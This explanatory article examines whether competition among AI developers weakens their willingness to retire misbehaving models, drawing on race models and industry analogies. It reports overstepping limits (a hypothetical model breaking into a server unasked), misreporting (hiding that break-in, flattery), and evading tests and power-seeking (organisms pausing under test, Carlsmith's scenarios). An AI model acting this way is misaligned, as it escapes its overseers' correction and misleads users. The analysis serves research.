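# Competition between AI developers and their willingness to retire capable but misbehaving models

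## What it means to retire a misbehaving model

An AI developer that finds its model deceiving users, cheating on tasks or acting beyond its authorisation can refuse to release the model, limit what it may do, or withdraw it from use. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform.

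Choices of this kind matter to a long-running dispute about whether people will keep control of advanced AI. Some writers, including Carlsmith (2022) in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, fear that capable systems will seek money, computing resources or influence over people in ways their designers never intended. One reply is that developers would notice early signs of this behavior and discard the models that show them. That reply relies on *corrective selection*, in which people choose which models to keep, copy and build on according to how the models behave. The counter-reply is that a developer with rivals close behind cannot be so selective. If it discards its best model and a rival does not, the rival gains the customers, and the public may get a misbehaving model anyway.

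### From training to release

A large language model starts as a network of numerical parameters, called weights, with random values. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next fragment of text well across a vast collection of documents. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Carlsmith gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It seemed to contain plenty of basic medical knowledge, but users had trouble getting it out, partly because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text rather than to help users.

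Developers turn the predictor into a product by training it further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a human rater, an automatic test or another model scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can produce misbehaviour because the score only approximates what the developer wants. In one of Carlsmith's cases, trainers rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same blocks. In another, human raters scored a robot hand on grasping, and the system learned to move the hand so that it appeared to the raters to be grasping.

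During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, called snapshots. Staff can compare snapshots on tests and choose an earlier one if a later one has learned a bad behavior, but they lose whatever else the model learned in between. The company may then use the chosen snapshot to write code or run experiments. This *internal deployment* can begin long before anyone outside sees the model. Developers often release a model in steps, first to a few partners, then to paying customers, and then to everybody. Some keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights and can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

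A developer can stop a model at many points. It can halt the training run, return to an earlier snapshot, withhold the model from its own staff, decline to sell it, or take it off sale. Carlsmith uses "deployment" for the moment when a system leaves the testing environment and gains influence on the world, though he admits that this moment is often unclear. Other things equal, he prefers failures to appear before deployment, because developers control a system better in the laboratory. He adds that a sufficiently capable system might break out of its test environment and gain influence nobody intended it to have.

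### Responses in order of cost

The cheapest response to misbehaviour is usually to *repair* the model, which means changing its behaviour through further training, filters or instructions while keeping its capabilities. A company may be able to do this without interrupting sales. It can also *restrict* (or "hobble") the model, which leaves it in use with fewer users, tools, features or permissions. For example, a coding model that has deleted customers' files might lose the permission to delete anything. Customers get a less useful product, and the company earns somewhat less from it.

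Delay costs more, because the new model earns nothing while rivals sell theirs. To *hold back* a model is to delay or refuse its release when it is otherwise ready, whether the wait is two weeks or indefinite. After release, a developer can *roll back* by replacing the new version with an earlier one. This disrupts customers who have built on the new version and makes the failure public. Withdrawing the model without a replacement is harsher. The most extreme step is to abandon the weights, which means writing off the computing time that went into them and building nothing further on them. A developer *retires* a model only when it takes the model permanently out of use or abandons it before release.

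This order is approximate. A developer loses little by rolling back a model the day after its release, while the old version is still running, or by withdrawing a model once a better successor is ready. A severe restriction can do the developer more harm than a short delay.

Even abandoning a model may not remove the cause of its misbehavior. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. If a faulty scoring procedure taught a model to cheat, the company can delete that model and then train a successor that cheats for the same reason. The aim is to remove the *disposition*, meaning a model's standing tendency to behave in a certain way, whether or not a given test brings it out. A repair that really changes the disposition may do more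 good than a retirement that leaves its cause in place. So the rarity of retirements would not by itself show that corrective selection has failed.

### Misbehaviour and dangerous capability

*Misbehaviour* is conduct that a model's developer did not want. A *dangerous capability* is a skill that people could misuse, and even a perfectly obedient model can have one. Announcements about delayed models often don't distinguish between the two, sometimes for good reason.

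Suppose a company has trained a model that finds software flaws better than most professionals do. In a test, an engineer asks it to fix a program. The model breaks into a neighbouring server to fetch a file, fixes the program, and leaves the break-in out of its report. The company postpones the release by two months and cites security. Part of the worry is that criminals would ask the model to attack a hospital, which the company could address by giving access only to vetted customers. But vetting would not address the risk that the model might break into a system unasked while working for an honest customer, and then conceal it.

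The two worries are hard to separate because the skill makes the unauthorised act possible. In Carlsmith's example, if Bob learns to hack into bank accounts, he becomes more likely to consider plans that involve hacking, even though his aims haven't changed. Someone who reads only the company's announcement can't tell how much of the two-month delay each worry explains. If the company would have waited just as long with an equally skilled but obedient model, the delay isn't evidence that developers discard models for misbehaving.

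### The argument from rivalry

The case that competition weakens corrective selection has five premises.

1. Developers detect the misbehaviour.
2. Holding the model back costs its developer ground to rivals.
3. Much of the harm the model may do falls on people other than the developer.
4. Rivals will not match the restraint.
5. A cheaper response than retirement is available.

If all five hold, capable but misbehaving models stay in use more often than they would if their developers had no rivals.

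The conclusion is a comparison, because a company with no rivals would still have reasons to keep a valuable model. Carlsmith lists seven things that might pull decision-makers towards deployment: profit, power, the chance to solve social problems, prestige, the momentum of scientific discovery, the need to keep up with a competitor, and the wish to prevent someone else from deploying first. Only the last two involve a rival. A monopolist would also be tempted to make cheap repairs instead of retiring the model. An example of a company shipping a misbehaving model therefore shows that competition was the cause only if there is some sign that the company would have acted differently without rivals.

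Detection is on the list because a developer that never noticed the misbehaviour cannot have kept the model in spite of it. If a model behaves well on every test and badly afterwards, the filter has failed, but competition is to blame only to the extent that it cut the testing short. In Carlsmith's account, how accurately a developer judges its own system depends on the effort it puts into gathering evidence. Competition can reduce that effort, because time spent on safety is taken from making the next system more capable.

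He compares the harm that falls on others to carbon emissions, where the emitter keeps the profit and everyone shares the damage. But he thinks the people who run a laboratory would suffer from a true catastrophe themselves, perhaps at once, whereas emitters mostly escape the consequences of their emissions. Still, any single release may raise the danger only slightly, so each developer can find the risk worth taking even though many such decisions add up to a large risk.

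The main reason to expect that rivals will not match a developer's restraint is their number. As more developers become able to build powerful systems, their scruples and estimates of the danger will vary, and some will not be careful even if most are. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win the auction. Careful developers can then fall behind, or they can release something that fails their own standards on the grounds that it is safer than what they expect competitors to release. Game theorists have built formal models of such races, but Carlsmith is wary of using them to predict how an industry will behave. Drug companies compete hard and gain a great deal from being first, yet there is no general race to the bottom on drug safety. Market forces, regulation and legal liability may have raised the minimum standard of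 safety.

Repairing a misbehaving model and releasing it costs less than retiring it, and the developer can still say truthfully that it acted on the problem. Carlsmith is pessimistic about whether this solves the problem. Penalising a model for lying may teach it to avoid the lies that get caught, and the training itself gives it information about which lies those are.

### Who relies on corrective selection, and who doubts it

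The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, expressed the hopeful view in 2020. He said that if progress is gradual, people should see the trouble well before it becomes catastrophic. He presumed, or at least hoped, that they would then stop building systems that "keep failing in this horrible, confusing way".

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives an economic reason for the hope. She observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. A slightly misaligned AI system does the job less well. A system whose alignment nobody can verify is also less attractive, even if nothing is wrong with it, because the user has to allow for the chance that something is. Buyers should therefore tend to prefer systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly, and where trust matters a great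 deal they may stay with people who use simpler tools.

Grace acknowledges that distrust is one force among several, and that a large enough advantage in ability would outweigh it. She also expects the market to settle on more independence for AI systems than is good for society, because some of the side effects harm people who are not party to the sale. She therefore accepts the third premise above. Because her mechanism works through customers, it gives a developer a strong reason to drop a model whose faults users notice and dislike, but a much weaker reason to drop one that flatters its users or harms other people.

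Carlsmith accepts that developers have commercial reasons to avoid some failures. If they cannot stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, the likely result is a shortage of profitable house-cleaning robots rather than many dead cats. Safety failures are also expensive. He cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders. He worries more about a model that is useful but inclined to behave badly. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than people, which would design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment, but would be inclined to seize power if that would bring them more. Even though everyone might know this, somebody would still use the chimpanzees during a pandemic, and those who declined would lose ground to those who used them.

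He doubts that early warnings would break this pattern. Recognising a fault doesn't fix it, more capable systems may produce fewer visible faults because they predict better what testers will catch, and some developers will carry on regardless. An example he takes from Luke Muehlhauser shows how faults can escape detection without any intention to deceive. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast digital organisms replicated in a simulation of evolution. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to pause replication in the test environment and resume it outside. When Ofria randomised the test inputs, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance and replicated faster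 afterwards. A developer that discards every snapshot with a visible fault runs some risk of similarly selecting for models whose faults its tests miss.

Still, Carlsmith does not think that correction is bound to fail. Serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, and he notes that people have held off from human cloning and cut back on nuclear power after accidents. Much depends on the "alignment tax", the extra resources or lost capability involved in making a system safe. If the tax is high and developers don't coordinate, the careful ones fall behind. His argument concerns future systems that plan strategically and seek power, though, and most misbehaviour developers have dealt with is milder. A company that fixes a model's habit of cheating on coding tests and then releases the model has not necessarily made the mistake he fears.

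Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, is the most doubtful of the three. He argues that evolution by natural selection needs only three conditions, none of them biological: variation among individuals, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and different rates of propagation. AI models meet all three, since developers make many different models, derive new ones from old ones, and copy the successful ones more. He expects the outcome to be bad. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will generally outperform the first. People will also more readily switch off a system that is easy to switch off than one tightly integrated into daily operations. By that reasoning, a model becomes harder to retire as it becomes more useful, whatever its disposition.

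Hendrycks supports the step beyond biology with the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let z be the rate at which a model misbehaves, w the number of successors that developers derive from it, and Δz the difference in misbehaviour between a model and its successors. Then

change in average z = [Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)] / average w

where Cov is the covariance and E the average over all models in the older generation. The covariance is the selection term: it is negative when developers build less on the models that misbehave more. The other term covers what happens between a model and its successors, including repair.

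In a hypothetical example, one model misbehaves in 2% of tasks and a more capable model in 10%, for an average of 6%. Developers derive one successor from the well-behaved model and three from the capable one. If the successors behave like their parents, the average rises to 8%. If repair halves the rate in the capable model's three successors, the average falls to 4.25%. Behaviour can therefore improve even when corrective selection is weak or, as here, when selection favours the worse-behaved line. This calculation uses true rates of misbehaviour. If repair only moves misbehaviour to places where nobody looks, the measured average falls even though the true average does not.

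The equation does not determine the sign of the covariance, and Hendrycks offers more theory than evidence that the sign is harmful. He shows that the leading systems have become harder to understand, from IBM's chess program Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, to language models with abilities their makers did not foresee. This shows that developers chose methods that gave up transparency for performance, but not that they saw a particular model misbehave and kept it. In one of his own examples, competition removed a faulty product. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure, but Microsoft's monopoly kept it going until users left for competing browsers such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft issued the last version in 2022.

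### How close the rivals are

The premise that developers who hold back lose ground to rivals is easier to quantify than the rest. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, into one measure of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in July 2026 that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus from OpenAI's rival Anthropic displaced GPT-4, through June 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

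On that record, a company that holds its leading model back for two months should expect another model to be in first place when it returns. The figure exaggerates the pressure in some respects. It tracks how long each model leads, so a company that overtakes its own earlier model shortens the median without losing anything to a rival. The steps between leaders have also become smaller, as The Decoder notes, and a developer that loses first place may be only slightly behind. The index also doesn't measure revenue, and customers who have built their work around one company's product may not leave over a few points on a composite scale.

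Followers are further back, though not by much. Since January 2026, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a capability gap about the size of that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A separate Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. "Someone else will release it anyway" is a much better argument against withholding a model for its dangerous skills than for its bad dispositions. If a developer withholds a model because of a dangerous skill, a rival's release of an equally skilled model a few months later undoes much of what the delay achieved. If it withholds a model because that model deceives its users, the rival's model may be just as capable but honest, in which case the delay has kept a deceptive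 model away from the public without lasting harm to anyone but the developer.

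## When holding a model back pays for a single company

Suppose a company finishes a model and then discovers a fault that its engineers need T weeks to repair. It can ship the model now or hold it back until they finish. Each week of waiting costs the company m, the margin the model would have earned after running costs, plus k, the value of the lead lost to rivals, for example when customers sign a year's contract elsewhere. The whole delay costs T(m + k).

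Let p be the chance that the faulty model causes a serious incident, and L the company's own loss if it does, through departing customers, compensation, fines and emergency repairs. If the repair removes the fault completely, waiting saves the company pL on average. A company that looks only at its own accounts holds the model back when

pL > T(m + k)

Let H be the harm that an incident would do to people outside the company, and r the chance that a rival's equally flawed model would cause that harm anyway. Waiting then spares those people p(1 − r)H on average. The company has no financial reason to count this amount, except where liability law makes it pay for part of the harm and so moves some of H into L.

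### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative, since outsiders can only guess at the real ones. A repair takes six weeks, and the chance of a serious incident without it is 5%.

| Situation | m + k per week | L | Cost of holding | Saving to the company | Decision | Longest delay that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rivals | $100M | $5B | $600M | $250M | Ship | 2.5 weeks |
| No rivals | $30M | $5B | $180M | $250M | Hold | 8.3 weeks |
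| Close rivals, and customers would desert after an incident | $100M | $15B | $600M | $750M | Hold | 7.5 weeks |

A week's delay costs a company without rivals little, because most customers who can't buy the model this month will buy it next month. Competition more than triples that cost, so the company releases the model. But competition also lets customers switch to a rival after an incident. If that possibility triples L, the company holds the model back despite the higher cost of delay.

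At these odds, a six-week hold pays off for the company with rivals only if an incident would cost it more than $12 billion, and for the monopolist only if an incident would cost it more than $3.6 billion. A monopolist with captive customers might well lose less than $3.6 billion, and so would ship a model that a company with rivals would hold back. Competition therefore raises the cost of delay but can also raise the penalty for getting caught, and the formula alone can't show which effect is larger.

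Suppose an incident would do $50 billion of harm to outsiders, and r is 0.5. Waiting spares them $1.25 billion on average, which is more than twice what it costs the company. In the case shown in the first row of the table, the company still ships the model. Its managers would hold the model back only if they valued preventing a dollar of harm to others at 28 cents or more of their own money.

The result is sensitive to r. At r = 0.9, the benefit to outsiders shrinks to $250 million. Even managers who counted that benefit in full would ship, because the two savings total $500 million and holding the model back costs $600 million. This calculation supports the argument that "someone else will release it anyway", but only if the rival's model has the same fault. A high r also weakens the penalty in the third row, because customers have little reason to leave a company if every alternative has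 the same fault.

The formula simplifies by treating k as the same every week, whereas a delay that ends the day before a rival's launch may cost far less than one that ends the day after. The lead changes hands so often that a six-week hold could easily run past such a launch. Also, no one can measure p the way an insurer measures the risk of fire. With rivals close and L at $5 billion, the company should hold the model only if p is above 12%, and two careful engineers could easily disagree about whether it is.

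Repair also usually reduces risk gradually. Suppose the first week of work cuts the chance of an incident from 5% to 2.5%, the second cuts it to 1.5%, and the third to 1%. With L at $5 billion, those weeks are worth $125 million, $50 million and $25 million to the company. If a week's delay costs $100 million, the company stops after one week and ships with a 2.5% risk. A monopolist that loses $30 million a week stops after two. In this version, competition shortens the hold but doesn't eliminate it, and an outsider who sees only that the company delayed the model would miss the difference.

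### What customers notice

A company loses business over a model's fault only if its customers notice the problem, trace it to the model, care about it, and have a better product to switch to. If a coding model deletes a customer's files, the first three conditions will usually hold within the hour. But customers may never notice a test result that a model invented in the middle of a long report.

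To allow for this in the formula, let v be the share of incidents that are discovered and blamed on the model. The company then saves pvL by waiting, while the saving to outsiders stays the same because undiscovered incidents still harm them. In the third row of the table, where customers would punish an incident severely, the company holds the model back only if v is above 80%. If v is 20%, waiting saves the company only $150 million, so it releases the model. A very large penalty can therefore have little effect on the company's decision when customers seldom detect the fault. Boeing's losses over the 737 MAX, by contrast, followed highly visible crashes.

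Volkswagen sold cars with a hidden fault. It fitted them with devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran, so neither buyers nor laboratories saw its real emissions. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of such cheating by Chopra and co-authors. They combined data on actual emissions, the strictness of standards, car prices and two measures of competition (the carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers). They found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

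Some faults are even worse for society because customers notice and like them. Flattery can be one, as OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update it rolled back in 2025. A company that fixes such a fault may lose customers to one that doesn't, so competition makes good behaviour more expensive without increasing the penalty for misbehaviour. There is little systematic data on how AI companies respond to that pressure, but a great deal on how garages do.

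### Customers who want the fault

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test, and it licenses private garages, petrol stations and dealers to do the testing. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which station they choose. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined about 28 million of these tests, done at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted the other stations within 0.2 miles of each one, roughly two city blocks, and checked whether stations with more nearby competitors passed more cars. They controlled for the make, model, age and mileage of the car, the neighbourhood and the year.

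Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points in the raw data and 0.09 with the full set of controls. Because 93% of cars pass, an increase of 0.07 points means that about one in every hundred cars that ought to fail passes instead. The first rival seems to have about three times the average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

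Stations had a clear motive to pass cars that should have failed. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so they couldn't attract drivers by charging less. Repair work was worth more than testing, and one estimate put it at over $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. Drivers who failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year. Stations also risked punishment, as the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 in 2010. In the formula's terms, an honest failure reduced the station's future business, a false pass carried a modest risk of punishment, and everyone else bore H.

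Areas with many stations differ from areas with few in many ways besides competition, so the comparisons within the data matter more than the overall figure. Bennett and colleagues identified 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or a utility's vans. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Similarly, competition had no clear effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

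A more direct sign of cheating is that competition increased leniency mainly where it was easy to hide. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 can pass with two indicators not ready, while newer cars are allowed only one, so the trick works better on the older cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points among the older cars and had almost no effect among the newer ones.

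Bennett and colleagues still caution that they can't definitively establish causation, since stations choose where to open. Competition was also far from the only cause of the problem. Earlier studies they cite, which looked at an older kind of test, estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. One more rival somewhat strengthens that existing temptation. New stations responded to rivals more strongly than established ones did, which is a reason to watch newcomers to a market as well as its leaders.

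### Rushing to be first

A scientist who gives up quality to publish before a competitor is a closer parallel to an early release than an inspection station that gives up honesty to keep customers. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, modelled the scientist's choice and tested the model on structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

In the model, two scientists may be working on the same protein, and neither can see how far the other has got. Let t be the time a scientist spends on the project, Q(t) the quality she reaches in that time, V the importance of the protein, and π her chance of finishing first. The winner gets a share a of the project's value and the loser a smaller share b. With a discount rate δ, she chooses t to make this as large as possible:

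e^(−δt) · V · Q(t) · [πa + (1 − π)b]

Working longer raises Q but lowers π. A scientist should stop when another week's work would improve quality by a smaller percentage than it reduces her expected reward. She should stop sooner when a is much larger than b, when competitors tend to start at about the same time, or when a competitor is likely to exist. V multiplies everything, so it has no direct effect on the best t, and scientists in this model rush important work only because its importance attracts rivals.

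Hill and Stein took their evidence from the Protein Data Bank, an archive to which scientists submit the structures they have solved. It records when each team collected its data, when it submitted its result, and how well the proposed structure fits the data. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's importance from what was known beforehand, such as its type, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of estimated importance with proteins at the 10th.

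Teams were over 60% more likely to race for important proteins, but they raced for only about one in ten of them. They finished the important proteins about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from data to submission, and the quality of those results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins had lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. Controlling for the size of the molecule made little difference, and the drop in quality persisted, at about half a standard deviation, when they compared projects led by the same scientist. The difference in speed became statistically insignificant in that comparison, so the evidence for haste is weaker than the evidence for poor quality. They also looked at government-funded groups whose task was to map many proteins, and who cared less about publishing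 first. Importance had a weaker link with low quality in those groups' work. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers believed they faced. Those who expected more said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

Specialists could see these faults, unlike Volkswagen's, because the databank reports the quality measures. But the scientific community gives most of the credit for being first, and a visible fault brings no penalty if people reward something else. A developer whose customers choose a model by its rank on capability tests might face the same incentive, even if it openly published how often the model misbehaved.

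Scientists may also overestimate what they stand to lose. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish it at all. iSchools, an association of university information schools, reports that these teams' projects were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and that the 877 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed greatly overestimated both their chance of losing a race and how much they would lose by it. A company likewise acts on its own estimate of k. If its managers think a month's delay will lose them the market, they will ship too early whether or not they are right.

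### Competition that saved lives

English hospitals are an example of competition having the opposite effect. Before 2006, doctors in the National Health Service mostly sent patients to a local hospital under standing arrangements, so a bad hospital kept its patients. That year, the government told family doctors to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals and introduced an online booking service that showed distances and waiting times. It also began paying hospitals a fixed price for each patient, based on diagnosis. Hospitals could keep any surplus but couldn't attract patients by charging less than their neighbours.

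*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) used the reform as a natural experiment. Hospitals with many neighbours suddenly had to compete for patients, while isolated ones carried on much as before, so comparing the changes in the two groups gives an estimate of competition's effect. This design is stronger than the one for New York's inspection stations because the pressure came from a national policy rather than from the hospitals' choice of location.

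According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), a summary of the study, survival 30 days after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. Hospitals achieved this without a detectable rise in total spending or spending per patient. Gaynor and colleagues estimated the benefit from fewer deaths at about $479 million a year.

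By 2007 patients had moved toward better hospitals, with planned admissions growing more at those with shorter waits, fewer infections and better heart-attack survival. People rarely choose their hospital during a heart attack, so the lower death rate suggests that hospitals trying to attract planned admissions improved their care more widely. Competition may have done this through better management. The American Economic Association also describes a later survey in which English hospitals with more competitors tended to be better run.

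The hospitals and the inspection stations both had fixed prices, so they had to compete on what their customers valued. Patients wanted to survive, which the public wanted too, while drivers wanted to pass the inspection regardless of their cars' emissions. This difference probably explains the opposite results better than the number of competitors does.

Even in health care, competition doesn't always help patients. In *Competition and Quality*, Burgess, Gossage and Propper studied an earlier NHS reform, in the 1990s, under which the bodies that paid for care chose among hospitals. Quality, again measured by deaths after heart attacks, appeared to be lower where competition was stronger. A plausible explanation is that the payers could see and bargain over prices but knew much less about which hospitals kept patients alive. A large firm buying an AI system may be in a similar position if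 it can see the price and benchmark scores but not how often the system deceives people.

### How far the comparison carries over

An AI developer that releases a faulty model may put it in front of millions of people in one day, whereas a New York inspector who passes a dirty car adds only that car to the road. Bennett and colleagues could measure a small effect because they had millions of separate tests to average over. A developer deciding on a release has little experience to estimate p from, and a bad guess affects every user at once.

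Fear of loss is also less likely to restrain a company when the possible harm exceeds the company's value, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $20 billion risks causing $500 billion of harm, L is capped at $20 billion, however many customers leave. At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected saving from waiting is therefore at most $200 million. Managers may still hold back because they would suffer from the disaster themselves, as Carlsmith suggests, but nothing in the data on garages or hospitals corresponds to that motive.

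An AI developer can often fix rushed work more easily than a biologist can. Improving a published protein structure usually takes a new experiment, which typically costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 on improving structures that the first team rushed, though later teams did recover most of the lost quality. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can often repair it within days of release, so shipping early does less harm when the fault is mild and the damage reversible. But the developer can't undo a data theft or a false medical report that somebody has already acted on.

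New York law defined what counted as a failure at the stations, and the state audited every station in 2010. No comparable standard defines how much deception is too much for an AI model, so customers may struggle to compare developers even when each publishes its own results. Rivals can fill part of that gap. Bennett and colleagues advise law-abiding firms to watch their competitors for cheating, and an AI company can do so by buying access to a competitor's model, testing it and publishing the results. That would raise v, the share of incidents that come to light, but only for faults that appear in ordinary use. A company whose own model has the same fault also has little reason to draw attention to it.

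## What race models say about a developer's lead

The value of a company's lead depends on what its rivals do, and their choices depend on what they expect from the company. The formula for a single company leaves this out by treating the value as a fixed weekly sum. In race models, several developers choose at once how much speed to give up for safety. Several later authors have built on the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2013 and *AI & Society* published in 2016.

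### The basic race

In one race model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

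Every team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same definition to firms. A firm that would go bankrupt if it came second has a high e even if its managers don't dislike the winner.

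Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only with a safety level slightly below s − D. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − D to the second team, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The second team overtakes if

s − D > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > D/e

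So the leader loses the race if its safety exceeds D/e. Less safety would only make its own victory more dangerous. It therefore chooses exactly D/e, or complete safety if D is at least e, as Armstrong and colleagues report.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win with a level of almost 0.4, and it would prefer that to the expected payoff of 0.3 from staying behind. At e = 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. For complete safety, the leader would need a lead of 0.5 at e = 0.5 and a lead of 1 at e = 1.

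*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also derives the second team's safety, which is (1 − e)D/e. In the example, this is 0.2 at e = 0.5 and zero at e = 1. In both cases the leader is safer than its rival by exactly D, so it uses its whole lead for extra caution. Its safety can exceed D only to the extent that its rival also takes precautions.

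### More rivals, and better-informed ones

If n teams draw their capabilities at random, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). Each additional team tends to narrow the lead and so reduces the safety the leader can afford. Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, not even their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

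| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are close in capability.

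These results depend on the settings. When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams reduces the risk, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With five teams and public capabilities, halving it cuts the risk from 67% to 45%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, extends this game and finds that a more fragmented industry devotes more of a fixed pool of resources to speed.

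### From precautions to discarded models

Discarding a misbehaving model requires a large lead. Suppose a company has a lead of D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, which allows a safety level of up to 0.4. Releasing its new model unchanged would give a safety level of 0.1, repairing it would give 0.3, and abandoning it for an earlier snapshot would give 0.7. The company's lead is large enough for the repair, but retiring the model would take a lead of 0.35. At e = 1, the company's lead would be too small even for the repair.

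This translation assumes that a developer gives up one unit of capability for every unit of safety it gains, but a company whose next model is nearly ready may give up very little by discarding the current one. Nobody can quantify D either. Benchmarks show how many weeks a model stays in first place, but there is no known way to convert those weeks into units of safety.

Another assumption of the game is that a disaster hurts every team equally. The result changes a good deal if it doesn't. Suppose a failure hurts only the company that causes it, and a follower that stays behind gets 1 − e whether or not the leader fails. The leader can then maintain a safety level of 1 − e + D, which in the example is 0.7 instead of 0.4. The follower is less tempted to overtake because doing so would expose it to a danger it could otherwise avoid. But if the harm falls only on outsiders, neither company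 loses anything by being unsafe, so neither takes any precautions, however large the lead. The harm from a model that flatters its users or deceives third parties may be closer to this last case than to the shared disaster that Armstrong and colleagues modeled.

In their game a team can choose any level of safety immediately, whereas real safety work takes time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point with a simple picture from Carlsmith's later work, in which a developer is safe only while the capability it can handle safely exceeds the capability it has reached. The paper argues that racing shortens the time researchers have with systems at each level of capability, so they learn less before the next level arrives. A lead is useful partly because it gives engineers time to find out why a model misbehaves.

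### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

Armstrong and colleagues give victory to the highest score, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with a lottery that favours the stronger competitor. If the two competitors' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where m now stands for decisiveness, or how reliably a better score brings victory. At m = 5, a competitor that is 0.2 ahead wins about 73% of the time. If it spends that whole advantage on safety, its chance of winning falls to 50%. At m = 50 it is almost certain to win, and giving up the advantage costs it half its chance of victory. As m grows without limit, the original D/e result returns.

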